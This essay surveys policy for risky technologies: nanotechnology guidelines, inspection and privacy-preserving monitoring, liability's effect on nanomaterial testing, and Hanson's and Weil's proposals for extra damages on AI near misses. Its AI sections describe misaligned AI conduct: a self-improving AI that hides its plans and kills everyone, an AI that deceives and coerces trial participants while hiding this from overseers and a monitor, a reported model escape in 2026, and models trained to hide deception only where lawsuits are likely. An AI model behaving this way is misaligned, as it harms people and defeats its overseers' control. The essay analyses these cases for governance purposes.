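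In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for the field. Drexler attended, along with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. The participants took as their model the safety guidelines for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s. Privately funded researchers had followed those guidelines voluntarily.

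The Foresight Institute's guidelines of June 2000 relied mainly on self-regulation. Developers were not to build machines that could copy themselves in nature. They were to make their devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", or on broadcast instructions, and to program in an expiry date. They were also to encrypt any blueprint a machine carried of itself, so that a copying error would make it unusable. The guidelines also called for legal liability for accidental or deliberate misuse, and for criminal prosecution where appropriate.

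In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine, arguing that humanity might have to give up some lines of research. The Foresight Institute invited him to discuss its guidelines the following month, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes this as a way of "closing the economic incentives loop". If insurers could tell which developers were careless, they could charge those developers more, as Michigan's insurers did with the owners of old fuel tanks.

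The June 2000 guidelines included a weaker version of the idea. They suggested insurance discounts for developers who certified that they followed the guidelines, and mentioned insurance requirements only as a possible future means of enforcement. A discount does little to influence a firm that doesn't have to buy a policy, and a firm that could never pay for the harm it caused has little reason to buy one. Even with a requirement, insurers would have had no past accidents on which to base a price.

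By 2004 Neil Jacobstein, who edited the guidelines, had turned them into scorecards on which developers, industries and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5. Self-rating costs little, but it gives a firm even more room to inflate its results than Gujarat's old system did, which required polluters to hire an outside auditor.

A change in the engineering probably mattered more. In a 2004 paper, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living machines that copy themselves. A factory could use specialised parts, which Jacobstein says would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb if removed. If so, honest manufacturers would never need a machine that could copy itself in the wild, and an inspector who found one would have strong evidence of wrongdoing, much as with a shell full of nerve gas. But the factory would still be a general-purpose machine, so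 an inspector would have to work out whether its owner was making medical equipment or weapons.

Jacobstein expected enforcement to be imperfect, but the guidelines suggest that inspections at unpredictable times, followed by swift and certain penalties, might work better than the alternatives. Experience with American air monitors supports unpredictable timing, since the air was dirtier on days when people knew the monitors were off. But surprise inspections deter only people who fear the penalty, and inspectors can't visit laboratories they don't know about.

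The guidelines also warn that very strict rules could drive research underground and leave law-abiding countries behind. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how strict is too strict. Yolo County's fireworks ban allegedly had the first effect, and any rule that is harder to obey than to evade might too.

The Foresight Institute hoped that organisations sponsoring research would adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein reports that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made this difficult.

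### Reynolds against prohibition, Altmann for inspection

Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, set out four problems with a ban: definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection. A ban on assemblers alone would leave most of the groundwork legal and push only the final steps into secrecy, while a broader ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Officials would have to approve every project close to what was banned, which would slow honest researchers and do little to stop dishonest ones. Inspectors would have no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals to look for, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves.

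The point about home-made tools may be out of date. The paper by Barrera and colleagues has 60 authors, all at one company, so the leading work now seems to take more than a good microscope. Reynolds expected telltale equipment to appear as the field advanced, but thought a ban would be too late by then. Inspection could still begin at that point, so the argument counts more against a ban than against inspectors.

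Reynolds thought the biggest problem with a ban was that it would have to be perfect. A ban that stopped 99.999% of the research would leave a few rogue states with the technology and everyone else without countermeasures. The Foresight Guidelines make a similar argument, with a figure of 99.99%. Imperfect compliance alone is not a reason to prefer guidelines to a ban, because guidelines that 99.99% of developers obeyed would leave the same few cheats. But under guidelines, law-abiding countries would have the technology too. The case against a ban therefore depends on whether those countries could defend themselves with it, which nobody can know until something like an active shield exists.

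Reynolds preferred modest regulation, with containment rules for laboratories, safeguards built into the machines and a strong professional culture in which colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss. Reynolds argued that severe rules can backfire, citing the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The law required such strict limits on toxic workplace substances that the agency had regulated only ten by 1990.

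The model was again genetic engineering, where similar rules had let an industry grow without a disaster. But the epidemics that early critics feared turned out not to be a real threat, so this record doesn't show that professional norms can contain a serious danger. Reynolds also conceded that the real problem with nanotechnology is deliberate abuse. Licensing might help a little, as it does with explosives, but determined criminals get around explosives licensing through theft, bribery and improvised mixtures.

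Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund University in Germany, approached the subject through arms control and concluded that much more demanding controls would be needed. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), he argued that preventing misuse in the long term would take "very intense inspection rights" and criminal law, according to the abstract reprinted in *Facing up to military nanotechnology*, a Foresight Institute blog post. He called molecular assemblers hypothetical, but expected that their military use would allow stocks of weapons to grow exponentially.

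*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft conference paper by Gubrud from the 1990s, explains why that growth would be dangerous. Most countries have enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Rivals that could repeatedly double their forces at little cost would each fear starting to build after the other, and once the forces were large, whoever struck first would have the advantage. Gubrud thought verified arms control could keep the peace, but only with unprecedented cooperation and restraint.

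Reynolds and Altmann were partly answering different questions, since Reynolds opposed a ban on research and Altmann wanted to prevent military misuse. They disagree more about how much inspectors could achieve. If arsenals could double in days, counting the weapons in a depot would tell inspectors little about how many there might be next month, so they would need access to the factories and their software. Governments may well refuse that access. In 2001 the United States rejected much less intrusive visits to biological laboratories, partly to protect trade secrets.

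### Monitoring that reveals only violations

Inspection as intense as Altmann proposed would expose a great deal of lawful private activity. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, describes a way to limit this. A network of sensors would monitor for dangerous uses of biotechnology, robots and molecular manufacturing, and would encrypt everything it recorded. Software would check the encrypted records against rules that everyone had agreed on in advance, and people would see a record only if the software detected a violation. The chapter compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about what is in a bag.

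Some of the necessary cryptography exists. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a picture shows a particular suspect. A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the network's operators might be able to prove that they followed the rules without disclosing the records.

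To keep the operators honest, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose that several independent parties run separate parts of the network and watch one another. If one part went rogue, the others together would be strong enough to stop it. The full system would be a version of Drexler's active shield, with robots that act on what the sensors find.

Even a network that worked as intended would expose some innocent people. Suppose it monitored ten million machines, ten of which were making weapons, and it caught all ten but also raised a false alarm for one innocent machine in 10,000. It would open the records of about 1,000 innocent owners along with those of the ten guilty ones. That is far better than opening all ten million, but whether the network reveals only violations, as promised, depends on how accurately its software recognises them.

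Duettmann, Miller and Peterson raise many doubts themselves. Telling dangerous uses from harmless ones would require monitoring at the scale of molecules, perhaps even inside people's homes, which they call an almost unimaginable degree of surveillance. The software would have only its sensor data to go on, and dishonest people might control some of the sensors. A network that hides most of the data it collects is also hard to audit. The other parties can see a robot attack somebody, but they may never find out that an operator has secretly leaked private records.

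The book cites a discouraging precedent. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on a prototype called ThinThread, which would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections, and any government able to build a network with such limits could just as easily leave them out.

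Deploying an active shield could start a war, because a country that expected a rival to switch on its shield first might attack beforehand. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson admit that they have no simple answer to this problem, and they also fear that a shield could amount to a permanent military takeover. They want to try anyway, because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive in some form, and think that without a deliberate effort it will lack even minimal controls on the people who run it.

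## Nanomaterials on sale: why fear of lawsuits can discourage testing

Molecular factories remain a proposal, but manufacturers already sell thousands of products that contain nanomaterials, which have structures smaller than about 100 nanometres. A human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide. EPA's *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping under Section 8* mentions paints, electronics, sports equipment and stain-free clothing. These products can't copy themselves or consume the biosphere, but some might make people ill decades after they inhaled or absorbed the particles, when it would be hard to prove the cause.

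### A hazard that is hard to trace

Carbon nanotubes, thin hollow fibres of carbon, cause the most concern because long ones resemble asbestos. *Nanotechnology Liability Outlook 2019* (Glady, 2019) cites two studies of mice. In 2008, Poland, Duffin and colleagues put nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw damage like that from asbestos. In 2017, Chernova and colleagues found that long nanotubes could cause mesothelioma, a cancer linked to breathing asbestos. Neither study shows how much nanotube dust a factory worker would have to inhale to fall ill.

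The evidence on other nanomaterials is less alarming or conflicting. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, counts sunscreens with tiny particles of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide among the best on the American market. The law professor Dana notes in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (2010) that one scientist found smaller titanium dioxide particles more harmful than large ones, while another found that size made no difference.

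Someone who sues must prove that the material can cause the disease and that it caused this particular case. Malloy (2011), in *Nanotechnology Regulation*, says this can be impossible when the disease appears long after the exposure. Dana gives the example of a skin cream. Few buyers know which creams contain nanoparticles, almost nobody keeps a record of the creams they use, and the eventual illness might equally come from smoking, diet or genes. Asbestos victims could prove the cause more easily because asbestos produces a distinctive lung disease, asbestosis. There is no particular reason to expect nanoparticles to produce a similarly distinctive disease.

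As Malloy points out, managers' pay and status often depend on short-term results, so a lawsuit that might come in thirty years has little effect on them.

### A company decides whether to test

Dana models a company that has put a wrinkle cream containing nanoparticles on sale and could now test it for harmful effects. The results would arrive partway through the years it expects to sell the cream. If the test finds a danger, the company withdraws the cream and fewer people are harmed, but earlier buyers also get the evidence they need to sue. If the company doesn't test, nobody will connect the cream with any illness until after sales have ended, if ever.

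The company's choice depends mainly on four quantities:

- **Damages** are the harm that buyers have suffered, which grows as the company sells more cream.
- The **standard of liability** is the share of those damages that the company expects courts to make it pay. It is 0 if buyers must prove that the company actually knew of the danger, and 1 if the company must pay even for dangers it could not have known about. Most American courts ask whether the company should have known, which falls somewhere in between.
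- The **chance of attribution** is the probability that outside researchers eventually trace the harm to the cream.
- The **research cost** is the price of the test.

Multiplying damages by the standard gives the company's liability. Its expected costs are then:

*without a test = chance of attribution × liability for the whole sales run*

*with a test = research cost + (chance the test finds the danger × liability so far) + (chance it misses the danger × cost without a test)*

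Here is an example with made-up figures. The cream is harmful, and will have done $20 million of damage by the time the test results arrive and $200 million by the end of its run. The standard is 0.5, so the company would owe $10 million at the first point or $100 million at the second. Outsiders have a 5% chance of tracing the harm. The test costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of finding the danger.

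| Choice | Company's expected cost | Expected harm to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $5 million | $200 million |
| Test | $10 million | $56 million |
| Test, with protection from claims if it finds a danger | $2 million | $56 million |

Testing would spare buyers an average of $144 million of harm, but it would double the company's expected costs, so a company that cares only about money won't do it. Testing would save the company money only if the chance of attribution exceeded about 11%.

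Liability is a bigger obstacle to testing than the cost of research. In Dana's example, the test is nearly free and practically certain to find the danger. The company would owe $3 million if it tested. If it didn't, it would face a 0.7% chance of owing $400 million, which averages $2.8 million, so not testing saves it $200,000 on average.

Testing the cream before it goes on sale carries no such penalty, because nobody has used it yet and so nobody can sue. But Dana expects early tests to miss most dangers, because methods for testing nanomaterials are immature and some effects may appear only after years of use.

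### Whether ignorance protects a company

Glady, a lawyer, warns manufacturers that they can be liable for dangers they did not know about but could have discovered with reasonable effort. The American Law Institute's Restatement holds sellers responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. But if no one tested the product, buyers have to prove what testing would have found. Dana cites the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, who calls this an "extraordinarily demanding" standard that effectively protects companies from liability even for many dangers they could have discovered.

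Strict liability would not solve the problem by itself. If courts made the company in the example pay for all the harm, testing would cost it $19 million and not testing $10 million, because a company that tests is far more likely to be caught.

Some manufacturers seem to have reasoned this way. Dana quotes a 1997 article by Wendy Wagner, who found that chemical makers appeared to believe that research into slow-acting harms invited lawsuits, and that defence lawyers encouraged this view. Malloy adds that a company might even suppress a safer but more expensive design, because its existence would help people suing over the old one. This is evidence about attitudes and doesn't show how many tests companies skipped. Some companies test voluntarily. DuPont, for example, worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, on a public procedure for assessing nanomaterials, and has published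 results for a few products.

Liability can therefore lead firms to avoid finding out what their products do, just as inspection can lead them to hide what they have. Avoiding tests is in some ways more effective than hiding things, because a court cannot recover the results of a test that never took place, whereas inspectors in Syria eventually recovered hidden rockets. It is also safer for the company than testing and hiding the results, as asbestos and tobacco companies learned when their internal knowledge came out.

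### Dana's remedy

Dana proposes that Congress protect companies from some claims if they test and monitor their products. A company that found a danger and withdrew its cream would not have to pay earlier buyers for failing to find it sooner. In the example, this reduces the expected cost of testing to $2 million, less than the $5 million cost of not testing. Some AI bills offer similar protection in return for audits instead of product tests.

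To qualify for the protection, companies would have to test a product both before and after it went on sale, since protection for later tests alone might lead them to skip the earlier ones. Regulators would supervise the testing, and the public would have access to the main results. A company that knew of a danger and did not disclose it would remain fully liable.

The most obvious objection is that people the product has already hurt could lose their compensation. Dana replies that without the test they might never have learned what hurt them, but concedes that nobody could tell whether this was true in a given case. He therefore prefers to leave at least some of the liability in place, require every company to carry insurance, and have the government subsidise premiums for those that test. Victims could then still collect compensation, though taxpayers would bear part of the cost and companies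 would lobby over the terms.

Another objection is that regulators know less than the companies and might accept weak tests. Critics of American drug regulation complain that companies press scientists for favourable results and that unfavourable studies disappear. Dana hopes publication would let outside scientists catch poor work, but companies would probably claim much of the data as trade secrets.

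Protection from lawsuits only removes a penalty for testing, so the reason to test still has to come from the liability a company expects if it doesn't test. If the company in the example thought there was only one chance in ten that its cream was harmful, not testing would cost it an average of $500,000, but testing would cost $1.1 million even with protection. A start-up that was sure its cream was harmful but had only $10 million to lose would face the same two figures. Dana's formulas also leave out the profit a company gives up when it withdraws a product. If the remaining sales were worth $10 million, an 80% chance of losing them would cost $8 million on average, as much as the protection saved. An insurance subsidy might help in all these cases, because it would also reward companies whose tests found nothing.

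Dana expects each company that participates to make others more likely to join. When one company publishes its results, outsiders learn more about similar products, which raises the chance that somebody will trace harm to other companies. The first companies to join would benefit least from this effect, so he suggests giving them larger subsidies.

Courts could instead impose higher damages on companies that had not tested, much as Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier increases damages for injurers who usually escape liability. In the example, any award more than twice the usual amount would make testing worthwhile, provided that companies that had tested paid only the usual amount and the others could pay more than $200 million. Dana considered a milder version, with strict liability only where outsiders discovered the harm, but thought it would face strong political opposition.

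*Size Matters* (Lin, 2007) proposes relying more on regulation. Every product containing nanomaterials would carry a label. Products with loose nanoparticles would also have to pass a screening before sale, and their makers would have to monitor them afterwards and post a bond to cover possible damage, as Texas oil drillers do for their wells. Labels would help victims work out what they had been exposed to, and the bond would ensure that there was money to compensate them. But even a company that can pay may still prefer not to find out whether its products are harmful.

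### What regulators asked for

EPA began with a voluntary programme, launched in January 2008, that asked companies for data without offering legal protection in return. It approached more than 150 companies. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had sent in information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in new testing. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in about two years.

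According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation*, EPA called its programme successful, but its report also estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. The report concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* adds that companies supplied toxicity data for at most a few percent of nanomaterials, and that EPA couldn't tell whether they had held anything back. Dana's model would predict this, but companies may also have stayed away because tests are expensive or because they wanted to protect trade secrets.

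EPA (2017) cited these gaps when it made reporting mandatory. Companies must now send the agency a one-time report on each nanoscale form of an existing chemical that they make or process, including what they know about its health effects. Chemical Processing's *Report Your Nanoscale Materials* notes exemptions for research and for firms with annual sales below $11 million, so the rule does not cover many of the start-ups least able to pay damages.

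The rule doesn't require companies to produce new data, so a company that has never tested its material can comply without learning anything about its safety. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* says 37 companies have reported since 2017, and the agency received 27 reports between September 2020 and August 2023. One material can go into many products, and some decline was natural because most existing materials were due for reporting by 2018. But EPA had expected far more reports. Its estimate of the yearly paperwork fell from about 40,000 hours to 961 when it began basing the estimate on the reports it actually received, according to EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024).

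American law is stricter about new chemicals, which include carbon nanotubes. A manufacturer must notify the EPA before making one, under the law that Forrest used as a model for regulating assemblers. The agency has reviewed more than 275 nanomaterials this way since 2005. It has limited how companies may use some of them, required respirators and gloves, and ordered tests when it thought they were needed.

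The European Union has gone further since January 2020 by requiring companies to supply specific safety data on the nanoscale forms of chemicals they register under REACH, its main chemicals law. Companies may not sell a material that the law covers without a valid registration. In Dana's terms, a company can no longer save money by not testing, as long as somebody enforces the rule.

Compliance was poor at first. The EU's chemicals agency had expected registrations for about 300 substances but received them for only 36, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020), and about half of the files failed a completeness check. Five years later, the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) reported that many files still lacked the required data. It called the rules a good first step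 and partly blamed a shortage of standard test methods suited to nanomaterials. Two pigment industry associations, VdMi and Eurocolour, reject much of this assessment, saying the files are complete and prove the materials safe. Even when companies have a duty to test, officials evidently still need to read the results and be able to reject them.

### The lawsuits that had not come

In October 2019 Glady found that there were still very few lawsuits over nanotechnology, although lawyers had expected many. *Nanotechnology Manufacturers' Duty to Warn and Potential Affirmative Defenses* (2011), in BNA's Toxics Law Reporter, had warned of a "potential tide of future 'nanotorts'", or injury claims over nanotechnology.

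The products may be safe, and some probably are. But mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, and companies began selling carbon nanotubes in quantity only in the 2000s, so most similar illnesses from nanotubes would not have appeared yet. People may also have fallen ill without suspecting the cause. Dana compares nanoparticles to hormone-disrupting chemicals, which are widespread in the environment in tiny amounts. Lawyers had discussed suits over these chemicals for years, but courts had imposed no liability, probably because nobody could prove how a particular dose had reached a particular person.

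The lack of claims has not reassured insurers. Glady reports that several offered cover in the industry's early years but became less keen as the industry grew, because they had seen too few losses to judge the risk.

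## AI: extra damages for incidents that could have been catastrophic

Makers of nanomaterials may escape lawsuits because nobody can trace the harm to them. Developers of advanced AI could escape even if everyone knew whose system had caused a catastrophe, because the damages would be far more than the developer could pay, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue.

The economist Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil have each proposed extra damages for near misses, smaller incidents that resemble a catastrophe. Raising the damages for the catastrophe itself wouldn't help because the developer couldn't pay them. A developer can still pay for near misses, and if the same precautions prevent both, the threat of extra damages should make the catastrophe less likely too. Unlike the damages multiplier for injurers who often escape court, which makes up for harms they didn't pay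 for, these extra damages are for a harm that never happened.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson's *Foom Liability* starts from a disaster scenario called "foom", in which a developer has an AI system improve itself. The system finds a secret method that makes it far more capable at almost everything, and its values change along the way. Its owners notice nothing wrong until it can hide its plans from them or resist them, and it then kills everyone.

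Hanson worries less about this scenario than many people do, and points out how many things have to go wrong in it. For every complete disaster there should be many incidents in which only some of them did, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. His formula makes the damages grow with the resemblance:

*D = (M + H) × Fᴺ*

*D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. Legislators would choose *M*, a fixed sum added to the harm, and *F*, a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm:

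- The AI was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent, pursuing goals through its own actions.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner was negligent in monitoring it.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Suppose an AI does $10 million of harm, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3. The damages are $11 million if none of the conditions holds, $891 million if four hold, and about $72 billion if all eight hold. The fixed sum, *M*, matters most when an AI behaves alarmingly but does little damage. With four conditions and only $10,000 of harm, the owner would owe about $82 million, compared with $810,000 if *M* were zero.

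Courts would not have to estimate the chance of human extinction. Hanson wanted a rule that people could accept whatever they thought of the danger, because it would impose little burden if foom is unrealistic and help a great deal if it isn't. But the formula gives every condition the same weight, and ordinary AI products now meet two of them by acting as agents and doing a wide range of tasks. If those two features contributed to a hotel booking error that cost a customer $1,000, the damages would be about $9 million. Legislators would need a much smaller *M* or a shorter list of conditions.

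Hanson would require developers to carry insurance and would make their liability strict, because courts can't easily judge how much care is enough with an unfamiliar technology. A 2024 addition suggests limiting what victims receive and spreading the rest much more widely, presumably so that nobody can profit from being hurt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless the world stops building it, wrote that if the regime "were enforced worldwide", he "could see it actually helping."

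The blogger Peter McCluskey tried to predict what would happen if countries agreed on strict liability for accidents of this kind and made developers insure against them. He offered these probabilities as vague intuitions:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A leaky ban: developers postpone risky training, but start-ups find ways around the rule | 55% |
| Little effect: companies press ahead whatever the insurance costs | 20% |
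| A delay of a year or two, with more safety research | 10% |
| A few large companies buy insurance and smaller ones drop out | 10% |
| A permanent ban, because insurers won't cover the research | 5% |

McCluskey put the chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, but thought that was a lot given the danger. He guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive. He thought it would most restrain a laboratory that was overconfident about safety but still responded to the price of insuring against a medium-sized accident.

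### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes basing the extra damages on an estimate of the risk. He relies on tort law, under which people sue for injuries and other private wrongs. Courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable.

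Often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil explained that strict liability would apply to each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous. The others would be liable only if a court found them negligent.

Ordinary compensatory damages would cover any harm that a developer or its insurer could pay for, and extra damages would account for the risk of anything larger. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. He would set the threshold between the two kinds of damages low at first and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance.

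The aim, according to Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In its simplest form the calculation is:

*extra damages per incident = expected uninsurable harm ÷ expected number of linked incidents*

Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion. If the developer should expect ten smaller incidents linked to the same danger, a court would add $100 million to the damages for each. The developer would pay $1 billion in extra damages on average, and a precaution that halved both the number of incidents and the chance of catastrophe would save it $500 million.

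*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a more concrete example. A company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. When the system can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and an AI meant to monitor it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm was $2 billion. That amount is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million on top of compensation for the harm they suffered.

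This charges the whole $2 billion to one incident, which is correct only if the company should have expected about one such incident. If the chance of any incident was one in ten, the company would have faced an average charge of only $200 million, and the right award would have been $20 billion.

### Which incidents should cost extra

Some AI failures have little to do with catastrophic risk. A chatbot may give bad medical advice because it gets facts wrong, and better fact-checking would not stop another system from deceiving its owners. Weil told AXRP that the extra damages should therefore depend on how much uninsurable risk the developer created and how much the measures that would have prevented the incident would also reduce that risk.

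Suppose the ten expected incidents in the $1 billion example are five deceptions and five factual errors, and only the deceptions are connected with the danger. If the developer owed an extra $100 million in damages for every incident, it could save $500 million by eliminating the errors, without making a catastrophe any less likely. If it owed extra damages only for deceptions, at $200 million each, it would have to halve the deceptions to save the same amount. Halving them would also reduce expected harm by $500 million if the danger fell in proportion.

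Small failures don't always share their causes with large ones. At BP's Texas City refinery, for example, a falling rate of minor injuries was no guide to the risk of an explosion. In AI, nobody has much evidence about which small failures share their causes with large ones.

### Catastrophes without warning

The scheme depends on a smaller incident happening first. Hanson argues that near misses should be common because the full disaster requires so many things to go wrong. This argument is less convincing for an AI that is good at deception, since it may reveal nothing until it can do enormous harm.

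Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the extra damages would not work for dangers that give no warning. They would also work badly if warnings were rare. If the chance of a single linked incident were one in ten, the award in the $1 billion example would have to be $10 billion, about the most that insurers will cover. If the chance were one in 100, the award would have to be $100 billion, and a judgment-proof developer would ignore most of it. Insurance requirements might help, because an insurer could demand precautions before anything went wrong.

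There has already been at least one serious warning. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It was the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a leading AI company and causing trouble outside. One case isn't enough to tell whether more dangerous systems would also fail early and visibly.

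### Preventing the incident but not the catastrophe

A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent smaller incidents without reducing the larger danger. For example, it could train a model not to deceive people in situations that usually lead to lawsuits, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Weil concedes that this could happen but sees no strong reason to think it likely.

His formula offers some protection, because the award should rise as the expected number of incidents falls. If a developer cut the five deceptions to one but left the $1 billion danger unchanged, the extra damages for the remaining incident should be $1 billion, so the developer would save nothing. But the court would have to know what the developer had done. If it kept awarding $200 million per incident, the developer would save $800 million by hiding the symptoms.

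Extra damages would increase a company's incentive to hide the incidents themselves. In the clinical trial, the company would owe $10 million in compensatory damages alone, but $2.01 billion with the extra damages included. It would have about 200 times as much to gain from keeping the participants from finding out what the AI had done.

### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

A jury would have to put a value on the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. In an AXRP interview, Weil gave two example risks: a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, and a one in a million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the figure that the interviewer attributed to American regulators, the first adds $1 billion to the damages. The second adds about $80 billion, even without counting future generations. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million instead, it would add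 $8 billion, so the award depends mostly on a tiny probability that no experiment can measure.

Weil expects each side to call experts, as they do when juries set damages for pain and suffering. The jurors would estimate how large the developer should have judged the risk to be when it deployed the system. They would also know how the system had failed, which would give them an advantage over a regulator, who has to set rules before any failure. Weil adds that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, even if nobody writes the estimate down.

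A regulator also needs an estimate of the expected harm, but it can often manage with a rougher one than a court needs to set damages. If a test for deception costs $1 million and removes at least 1% of the danger, it is worth requiring whether the expected harm is $200 million or $20 billion. The same uncertainty changes an award of damages by a factor of 100.

Weil also told AXRP that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they err in both directions, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This works only for developers that can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of juries would award $200 million and the other half $3.8 billion. A developer with $3 billion would pay only $1.6 billion on average.

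### Harms that lawsuits don't reach

Some dangerous decisions never lead directly to an injury. Weil imagines that Meta publishes an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and the system OpenAI releases hurts somebody. Meta helped cause the harm by speeding up the race, but no court would hold it liable. But Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a biological weapon. Weil concludes that open-weight models may need some direct regulation.

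Developers can also move to countries with weaker rules. Foreign victims could still sue, but might be unable to collect if the developer kept its assets at home. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts the United States and China would agree to one. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues more generally that national liability systems fit AI poorly, because companies in several countries may build and run a single product. For example, if an Asian company based a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, it would be legally unsettled whether the American company was responsible for bad advice.

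Governments are even harder to sue, because they are usually immune unless they consent. Weil also expects officials to care more about politics than about damages paid from public funds. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would do little to restrain them.

### What the law allows now

American courts could not easily make such awards today. They generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which the victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. They also hesitate to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that ratios of ten to one or more would rarely be constitutional. The ratio in the clinical trial example is 200 to one.

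Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios, and that state courts can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He would prefer legislators to act, because developers need to know about the extra damages before they decide what to build, and a court can announce a new rule only when a case reaches it. A statute might not overcome the limit on ratios, since that limit comes from the Constitution. Weil also suggests that legislators direct part of the damages to a fund for AI safety.

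### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave tort law a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until governments properly regulated frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms or change quickly enough, and worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

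Weil answered that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so regulators can't write down the steps. They can require established precautions, but they have no good way to make a company look for new ones. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look, and to delay a release if it finds nothing. His opponents had acknowledged that only strict liability creates this incentive, because a developer can usually satisfy a negligence rule by following established practice.

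Weil argued that strict liability stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If a project benefits people who don't pay for it, the government can subsidise it. He expected regulation to hold back more innovation for the same gain in safety, because some rules would inevitably be too strict and others too lax.

The two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Weil accepted that developers may need security rules and government help to protect their models from foreign spies, and his opponents wanted to keep tort law. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, later objected from the other direction. He supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that a moratorium would leave a regulatory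 vacuum. He was still presenting liability as central to AI governance in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In 2026 Ramakrishnan, who had co-written the 2024 article, defended negligence against strict liability, partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their products. Suppose a chatbot's answers about safe doses of a medicine are worth an average of $10 each to users and others, earn the developer 10 cents, and do an average of $1 of harm because a few people misuse them. Under strict liability the developer loses an average of 90 cents per answer, so it will make the chatbot refuse. Under negligence it can let the chatbot answer, provided a court would consider that reasonable.

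Weil's subsidies would not solve this problem unless they were tied to particular answers, because a developer with a general grant for AI research gets the same amount whether or not its chatbot answers. The same problem arises with some dangerous abilities, since a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders as well as attackers. It is a weaker objection to extra damages for an AI that deceives its owners, because that failure has no obvious benefit to preserve.

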